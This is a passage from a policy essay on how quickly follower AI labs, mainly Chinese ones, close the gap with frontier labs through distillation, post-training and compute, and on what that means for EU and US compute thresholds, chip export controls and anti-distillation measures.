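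Smaller labs probably don't have an advantage in inventing new methods. A shortage of chips does push researchers towards efficient designs, and a small lab loses less when a risky run fails. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes the analyst Brendan Burke as saying that Chinese labs made attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to all the others, about ten times cheaper. But attention is only part of the total computation, and leading labs can adopt published methods too. They can also run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for prices. Epoch notes that the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

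Copying a method is easier than inventing one. For example, a small academic team reproduced much of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's version scored about 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and it used about half the compute. Epoch still doubts that copying can offset a tenfold gap. A lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the rival would keep improving during that time. Leaders also copy from followers, especially those that publish their work.

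Chinese labs may be able to buy some of the expert-labelled data that American labs train on. AI Proem, in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, repeats an anecdote from people in the industry that an American lab pays about $10 million for such data and gets one or two months of exclusive use, after which Chinese labs can buy part of it for $1–2 million. If so, "months behind" would partly reflect the time Chinese labs spend waiting for the data to go on sale, buying it and training on it. One or two months of exclusivity plus a three-month training run would make four or five months, close to the delay used in the example.

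Nobody has verified this, and some of the newsletter's other anecdotes are doubtful. Its sources said that many Chinese labs wait for DeepSeek's next open base model, and that Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek V3. But Moonshot reports that it did its own pretraining for K2, the base of K2.5, so at most it borrowed V3's design.

Epoch thinks that using the leaders' models helps most, because distillation favours the follower. Osmonbekov reported that the FBI and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of extracting "capabilities worth billions" this way, and that China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless". Epoch expects even this route to give a several-fold saving rather than a tenfold one, and followers still have to build their own RL environments. It concludes that the three routes together narrow a tenfold gap without closing it, but doesn't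 rule out a surprise as large as reasoning models. The advantages in the table, mostly between 2 and 6 times, are consistent with this.

### Wider access and better performance

Capabilities spread even if the lag stays constant. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. Through the access effect, a given level of capability costs less to reach each year, so more people can afford it. Through the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model each year, which helps the largest spenders too.

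Pilz and colleagues give the example of a large company that pushes the frontier, a smaller company, and an individual developer. At first, none of them can train a model with some new ability. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to, then the smaller one, and finally the individual. By then, the large company has moved on to abilities the others lack. Leaders have also been raising their budgets, which Pilz and colleagues expected to widen the gap further.

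The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, computing power per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Combined with a threefold annual algorithmic gain, this cuts the cost of training to a given capability by a factor of about 4.5 each year. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost $22 million after one year and $5 million after two. With the 20-fold catch-up rate instead of the threefold gain, it would cost about $3 million after one year. These figures exclude the experiments needed to get the final training run right.

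When useful performance has a ceiling, leaders gain little from further progress while followers keep catching up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so being first no longer helps anyone. Some office work may be approaching a similar ceiling. A cofounder of Larridin, a company that measures AI use, told Osmonbekov that in the work it tracks, recent GLM and Kimi models do around 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. The frontier's lead hardly matters to customers for those tasks.

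When a frontier model gains a dangerous ability, the time before other models catch up can be used to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading companies could use their models to find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers using weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this approach would work in every field, because attackers in biology may have an advantage that a better model can't remove.

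### Scale, recipe or both

Forecasts also depend on what the lead consists of. The table shows how much of a hypothetical seven-month gap would remain if the follower got the leader's recipe or equal compute. In each of the first two rows, one cause accounts for 80% of the gap. The third row uses the two hypothetical labs from earlier, where strong post-training alone recovered 15 of the 60 points and a strong base alone recovered 20.

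| What the lead consists of | After getting the recipe | After getting equal compute | After getting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly scale | 5.6 months | 1.4 months | None |
| Mostly recipe | 1.4 months | 5.6 months | None |
| Mostly the two combined | 5.3 months | 4.7 months | None |

The follower would also need time to train the new model, so none of these gains would be immediate.

Only companies and countries that can build large data centres could catch up if the lead comes mostly from scale. If training methods account for most of it, many developers would reach each new level within months, and a leader could stay ahead only by continuing to invent new methods.

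In the third case, other companies with large data centres could use a leaked recipe almost fully, while a small lab would gain much less. New methods would spread quickly among a few leading labs and slowly to everyone else. The chess experiments fit this case best, as does Zhang and colleagues' finding that newer methods for mathematics helped mainly large base models. Xiaomi's two models are a counterexample, because the weaker one gained more from RL. A mixture of the cases, leaning towards the third, seems most likely, but no one has tested this on frontier models from rival labs.

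### What would change the lag

Followers can't distil from a model they can't use, so copying becomes harder if leaders keep their best models back for longer. The lag behind public models then also understates the lag behind the leaders' best ones. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for three and a half months before the company released a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, to the public. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggested in July that such delays explained much of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up. It extended the trends of individual companies and projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would each match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, between eight and nine months after that model's April launch.

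AI-assisted research could favour the leaders, who have the best models and the chips to run many copies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month. Spending doesn't measure output, but there are signs that output has risen too. According to Epoch AI, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. But followers have similar tools, and Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, which speeds up experiments.

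Measuring the leader's advantage in months can miss most of the growth in its effective compute lead. Suppose the leader's agents gave it an extra twofold gain each year, which it kept secret. After one year, the gap in effective compute would double, from 4.9-fold to 9.7-fold. But the lag would grow only from seven months to eight, because the leader would also be advancing 30-fold a year instead of 15-fold.

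Slower growth in compute lengthens the lag between leaders and followers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has grown faster than the world's, which Epoch AI warns can't last. Together they had perhaps 15–20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Their growth would then have to slow unless chip production sped up a great deal. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year for both leaders and followers, a tenfold gap would mean a lag of 14 months instead of 10, although the follower would be no further behind in capability.

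Until then, the gap may widen. If a follower's compute triples each year while the leader's quadruples, the follower falls another 1.4 months behind annually. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month gap, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. In the model, the lag grows from seven months to nine if the compute gap grows from 10 times to 16 times, or if followers' efficiency advantage shrinks from about 2 times to 1.3 times.

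Stronger open base models would shorten the lag for everyone who builds on them. Cursor released Composer 2 within about two months of Kimi K2.5, without pretraining a model itself. But this depends on someone continuing to publish good weights, and Epoch AI points out that companies keep changing their minds about whether to do so. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta has moved away from the open strategy it championed in 2024, though it plans to publish some versions eventually. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success.

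A slowdown by American labs would let followers catch up, but how soon depends on where the followers' progress comes from. If the leaders stopped entirely, a follower seven months behind would catch up in seven months at its old pace. If all its algorithmic gains had come from the leaders, those gains would stop too, and it would need about 12 months with growth in compute alone. It could still distil from models already on the market, which would help it reach the leaders' level but not pass it.

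### Narrow and broad capabilities

A lab behind the frontier can catch up sooner in one skill than in all of them, because it can concentrate its data and RL on that skill. Epoch AI expects distillation to reduce the compute needed for a narrow skill by far more than several-fold. Cursor came close to the frontier in coding, but there is no comparable evidence that it progressed elsewhere. Some narrow abilities need little compute to begin with. Pilz and colleagues note that an early AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, which appeared in the same year. They warn that specialised biological models could become dangerous without approaching the frontier in general ability.

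Tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, show that one model's lag behind the frontier can vary by task. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that it matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. On longer exercises, in which a model has to work through a simulated network, it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

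But the subject alone doesn't determine the lag. On Barry's cyber version of the ECI, the next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, longer than Epoch's four-month average for open models in general. Task length may explain part of the difference. A short task tests one skill that a follower can train for directly, while a long one needs planning, recovery from errors and broad knowledge together, and a single weakness can make the whole attempt fail. Forecasters who need to know when a particular ability will be widely available should therefore measure the lag on that ability, at the relevant task length, instead of relying on a general index.

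## What the evidence implies for compute thresholds and chip export controls

Governments use compute thresholds, measured in FLOP, to decide which models a developer must test and report on, and export controls to limit who can buy the chips to train them. Lawmakers designed both when nearly all of a leading model's training compute went into pretraining. If post-training can bring a smaller model close to the frontier, some capable models may fall outside the rules. How often that happens depends on how much compute the post-training takes and whether the rules count it.

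### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

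Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company should estimate its compute before the main pretraining run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It can object that the model is well behind the most advanced ones if it supplies evidence such as benchmark scores, but not that its safeguards make the model safe. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

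A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. While the Commission was drafting the guidelines, Out-Law News reported that the AI Office assumed no existing modification was large enough to make the modifier responsible for a systemic-risk model.

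The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, RL or other material changes. A "frontier developer" must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release, and must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic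 risks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million in compute, as well as models distilled from them. In March 2026 the state dropped the cost test and the distillation clause and adopted California's approach, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An Illinois bill was awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with a federal draft.

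That draft, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, so it could displace the state thresholds. LawAI called it the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte put forward another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would have the federal government oversee how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

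### Composer 2.5 under these rules

The table applies the two thresholds to models whose compute outsiders have estimated. Some of the models predate the laws, so the table shows which models fall above or below each threshold, not which developers have legal obligations today.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Over 10²⁵ (EU) | Over 10²⁶ (California, New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
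| MiMo-V2.6 Pro | 7.6 × 10²⁴, pretraining only | Not from pretraining alone | No |
| Composer 2.5 | About 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2–5.7 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Composer 2.5 is a good test because Cursor built it on an open base below the European threshold and then spent almost six times the base's compute. Moonshot, which made the base, isn't presumed to have a systemic-risk model. Cursor used about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 18 times the one-third limit, so under the guidelines it becomes the provider of Composer 2.5 in the EU. It also has to count the compute used to train the base, which brings the total to four times the threshold. Cursor would therefore have had to notify the Commission, probably while still planning the training, and would owe the full set of systemic-risk duties. The Commission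 could not fine it for failing to meet them until August 2026, three months after the model's release.

The conclusion is uncertain for a smaller base model, because it rests on the general rules for adding up compute. The Commission's instructions for modifiers spell out only the case in which the original model already posed systemic risk. It's also unclear which of the guidelines' two definitions of training compute governs the one-third test when the base is small. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a company counts all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For other models, it counts only the compute that directly updates the weights, which might leave out the attempts a model generates during RL.

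Generating and grading attempts took more than half the cost of Xiaomi's RL run, so whether that work counts as training compute could decide if a model near the limits exceeds them. Composer 2.5 exceeds them either way. If only 43.5% of Cursor's compute counted, which is the share Xiaomi spent on updates, the total would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above both limits even without the base model's compute.

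The one-third rule works less well for small modifications. The Commission chose that fraction because it expected a modification of that size to change a model significantly. But DeepSeek's RL for R1 took well under a third of V3's compute and still made the model much better at mathematics. An outside company that did the same to V3's base wouldn't have become the provider of the modified model. Companies could also take a model past the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in steps. If three companies in turn each increased K2.5's total training compute by 30%, the total would reach 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but no company would have added more than a third.

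Composer 2.5 falls below the compute threshold in California's law. The larger model that Cursor announced in May 2026, at roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be covered from the start of training, because the law's definition includes a developer that has begun a run and intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold.

California's treatment of inherited compute is less clear. Suppose one company trains an open base model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 4 × 10²⁵. The finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so it seems to be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10²⁶. A court could still count the first company's run, since the definition of a developer refers back to the rule for counting compute. Otherwise the law would cover the model but hold no developer responsible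 for it.

### What a training threshold leaves out

The European count of training compute is broad. A company that generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100. But it can leave out failed experiments and the compute used to train a reward model or any teacher model it distils from.

The last exclusion is the most important for followers. Suppose a company trains a model on 85 billion tokens of answers from a rival's model, the top of the range for Moonshot's alleged use of Claude, and the rival's model has 100 billion active parameters (an invented figure). At two operations per parameter per token, generating those answers took 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.2% of the European threshold. Training the rival's model might have taken thousands of times as much compute, none of which counts towards the new model's total.

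There are good reasons to exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total. The student doesn't gain everything the teacher learned, and the student's developer usually can't find out how much compute a closed rival used. If the full amount counted, a tiny model trained on a few thousand of GPT-4.5's answers would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

New York's original distillation clause was meant to avoid that problem. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), it applied only if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in compute. That would have exempted most of the examples discussed here. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on one pass through R1's fine-tuning data, an estimated 6.4 billion tokens, takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP and costs less than $2,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The clause also referred to training a smaller model from a larger one, so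 it might not have covered a follower whose model was larger than the one it distilled from.

Neither law's threshold counts scaffolds or the compute a model uses after release. Omitting scaffolds probably matters less, at least in software engineering, where suitable scaffolds give similar scores. Omitting inference compute is more serious because a user can increase it long after the developer has calculated the model's total, with much the same effect as more RL. A regulator could instead look at the companies that supply the compute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's defunct SB 1047 would have placed duties on compute providers, whereas SB 53 and RAISE cover only developers.

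### The case against training thresholds

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that nearly every major rule for frontier AI relied on the outdated assumption that larger pretraining runs are the main source of new capabilities. When that assumption held, regulators could trace chips to a few large companies and roughly predict what the next model could do. If reasoning and other methods become the main source instead, more companies will reach the frontier by more varied routes, and rules based on scale will miss some of those companies.

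Caputo thought the European threshold would matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. The AI Office can't test every general-purpose model, so it needs a cutoff to decide which ones to examine. That cutoff might fail to capture the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators stretched the phrase about cumulative training compute "quite far".

The Commission's guidelines, published six months after Caputo's paper, now count fine-tuning and private synthetic data along with pretraining, and California's law explicitly includes RL. Post-training has also grown, so a rule that counts every stage covers models like Composer 2.5 that a threshold on the original pretraining run would miss. Caputo's evidence that pretraining was ending now looks weaker. The paper reported that leading models used around 15 trillion tokens and that companies already seemed to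 be running short of data, but Xiaomi has since pretrained two models on at least twice as much text.

Even so, total training compute remains a poor guide to capability. Grok 4, which is above both thresholds, took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which is below both, yet they scored 147 and 148 on the ECI. Counting post-training properly wouldn't fix this, because the estimate for K2.5 already includes its later pretraining, and RL would have to add more than 70% to bring it over the European threshold.

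Defenders of thresholds can reply that compute is only a first filter. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy, but it is practical because a company knows the figure before training and outsiders can roughly estimate it. A filter that misses some models is acceptable if there is another way to catch them. In Europe, the Commission can designate those models individually, but it gave the criteria for doing so low priority for 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026).

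The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold also covers more models every year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating the figure, which it can do without a new law. MLex reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it.

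Whether to raise the threshold depends on its purpose. Frontier compute budgets grow about fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise with them. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, an ability that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 takes 10²⁵ in 2026, and a threshold meant to cover models with a particular dangerous ability would have to fall. A single threshold can't serve both purposes. Raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt GPT-5 and Composer 2.5 along with many less capable models.

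### Capability tests and company spending

A rule could instead apply to any model that reaches a certain benchmark score. It would cover gains from distillation, RL and better data, since it wouldn't matter how the model got its abilities. European law already takes a similar approach, because a model's legal status ultimately depends on whether its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can add benchmarks to the criteria, and under the guidelines, companies that contest their status should describe expected tool use as well as scores.

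Tests can only happen after training, however, and a different scaffold can move a model's score across the threshold. One benchmark wouldn't be enough, since a model such as Kimi K3 can lead on one kind of task and trail far behind on another. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could also train its model less on the tasks the law tested.

Rules based on a company's total spending would cover much that a per-model count leaves out, including experiments. New York's original law partly did this by defining large developers as those that had spent at least $100 million in total on training frontier models. If the threshold applied to all R&D compute, $100 million would cover OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, based on their disclosed figures, while $500 million would cover only OpenAI.

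But spending is a poor measure of any one model's risk. A company that copies successfully spends less as a result, and part of the total may go to unrelated products, such as MiniMax's video model. California and New York now use revenue for their upper tier, which reflects a company's ability to afford compliance rather than how capable its models are. A well-funded laboratory with little to sell could stay below the revenue threshold.

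The evidence on post-training favours using compute or spending to identify which developers to watch before they train anything, then using tests to decide which models need the strictest treatment. The tests also have to cover some models below the compute threshold, particularly those built by distillation or on a strong open base model. California has a chance to reconsider its definitions soon, because its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to them by 1 January 2027, taking into account how easily outsiders can verify them.

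### Chip export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips mainly to keep China from training the most capable models. Arguments against these controls often claim both that post-training produces much of a model's capability and that it takes little compute. Only the second claim weakens the case for the controls, because if post-training were important but took a lot of compute, a country short of chips would fall behind in both pretraining and post-training.

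The first claim is well supported. The second is true mainly of methods that someone else has already shown to work. DeepSeek's RL for R1 and Xiaomi's for its smaller model each cost less than $1 million. But Cursor needed far more compute than its base model did to get close to the frontier in coding, and most R&D compute goes to work other than final training runs. Chip controls make all of that harder. They also limit how many customers a company can serve and how long its models can think for each one.

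RL uses chips differently from pretraining because much of the work is generating attempts, which is inference. To write one token, a model uses each active weight for only about two operations, so chips often spend more time fetching weights from memory than calculating. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. A control based only on arithmetic speed would therefore restrict RL less than pretraining.

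The chips that generate attempts also don't need to be in one place. In pretraining, thousands of chips have to combine their corrections to the weights after every step, often every few seconds. In RL, each site can run its own copy of the model, send back finished attempts and receive new weights from time to time. Sending a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. That is short compared with the roughly 43 minutes it takes to write one attempt of 130,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second.

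This makes smaller or scattered data centres more useful to a Chinese developer, including ones it rents abroad. CNAS lists remote access to foreign hardware, chip smuggling and domestic chips as the ways China tries to close the gap in computing power. Scattering chips has limits, though, because updating the weights still works best on closely connected ones. A company with a tenth of its rival's chips also generates about a tenth as many attempts, wherever the chips are.

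Copying through distillation weakens the controls more. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, it cancels a threefold disadvantage in chips, which shortens the lag by about five months in the simple model. Abandoning the controls would help the follower by a similar amount if it let the compute gap shrink from tenfold to threefold. Distillation therefore offsets part of the controls' effect, but the controls still matter because a follower with both more chips and strong models to distill from would be even closer to the frontier.

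These figures are only as reliable as the model used to produce them, and nobody knows how large the compute gap would be without controls. CNAS says the controls have left China with a growing compute deficit, while Epoch thought in April that the gap was roughly constant. The evidence is consistent with chip controls delaying a follower by months, but it gives little reason to expect them to hold a capability back for years, especially once a company has published the weights of a model that has it.

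### Limits on distillation and model access

American policymakers have begun to address copying directly. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter foreign groups that extract capabilities from American models. The next day, in a memorandum, NSTM-4, the White House science office described "industrial-scale campaigns" based mainly in China and promised to help American companies defend themselves.

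CNAS argues that officials shouldn't wait for a precise measurement of the damage from distillation. Distillation gets around the security that protects a model's weights, since the attacker needs only the model's answers, and limiting it would affect followers but not the leaders' own training. On the evidence so far, this is a reasonable case for inexpensive measures but a weaker one for costly measures, because the size of the benefit is unknown and followers can use other teacher models.

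Enforcement is also difficult. CNAS describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If R1's estimated 6.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning data were split across 20,000 accounts, each would supply 320,000 tokens. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, that is about 13 to 32 exchanges per account, no more than an ordinary customer might make in a day. Companies can't detect such a campaign from volume alone, so they have to look for repeated prompt patterns, shared payment details or accounts that all switch to a new model at once. According to CNAS, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours when Anthropic released a new model.

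No single company sees all of these signs. Amazon offers Claude through its cloud service and promises not to share inputs or outputs with the model's developer. Other services pass requests on to several developers at once. Sharing more information would make campaigns easier to find, but it would weaken privacy promises that business customers rely on. Cloud companies also have less reason to act than developers, since they earn money from whichever model customers choose.

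A broad ban on distillation would also catch legitimate work. OpenAI sells tools for distilling its own models, and Ai2 used other models' reasoning traces to train Olmo 3. CNAS therefore defines the problem by unauthorised access for a foreign adversary's benefit, rather than by the use of distillation. This protects most research but requires companies to know who their customers are.

Developers can also give followers less to copy. Many American companies already hide their models' full reasoning, although CNAS warns that carefully written prompts can sometimes extract it. The strongest measure is to delay public release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. But a delay also withholds the model from paying customers and outside researchers, and giving selected organisations early access concentrates the benefits among them. Nor does a delay necessarily remove legal duties. Andrš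 (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may cover models that companies never release publicly. Under the Commission's guidelines, using a model internally for work essential to a service the company sells can be enough.
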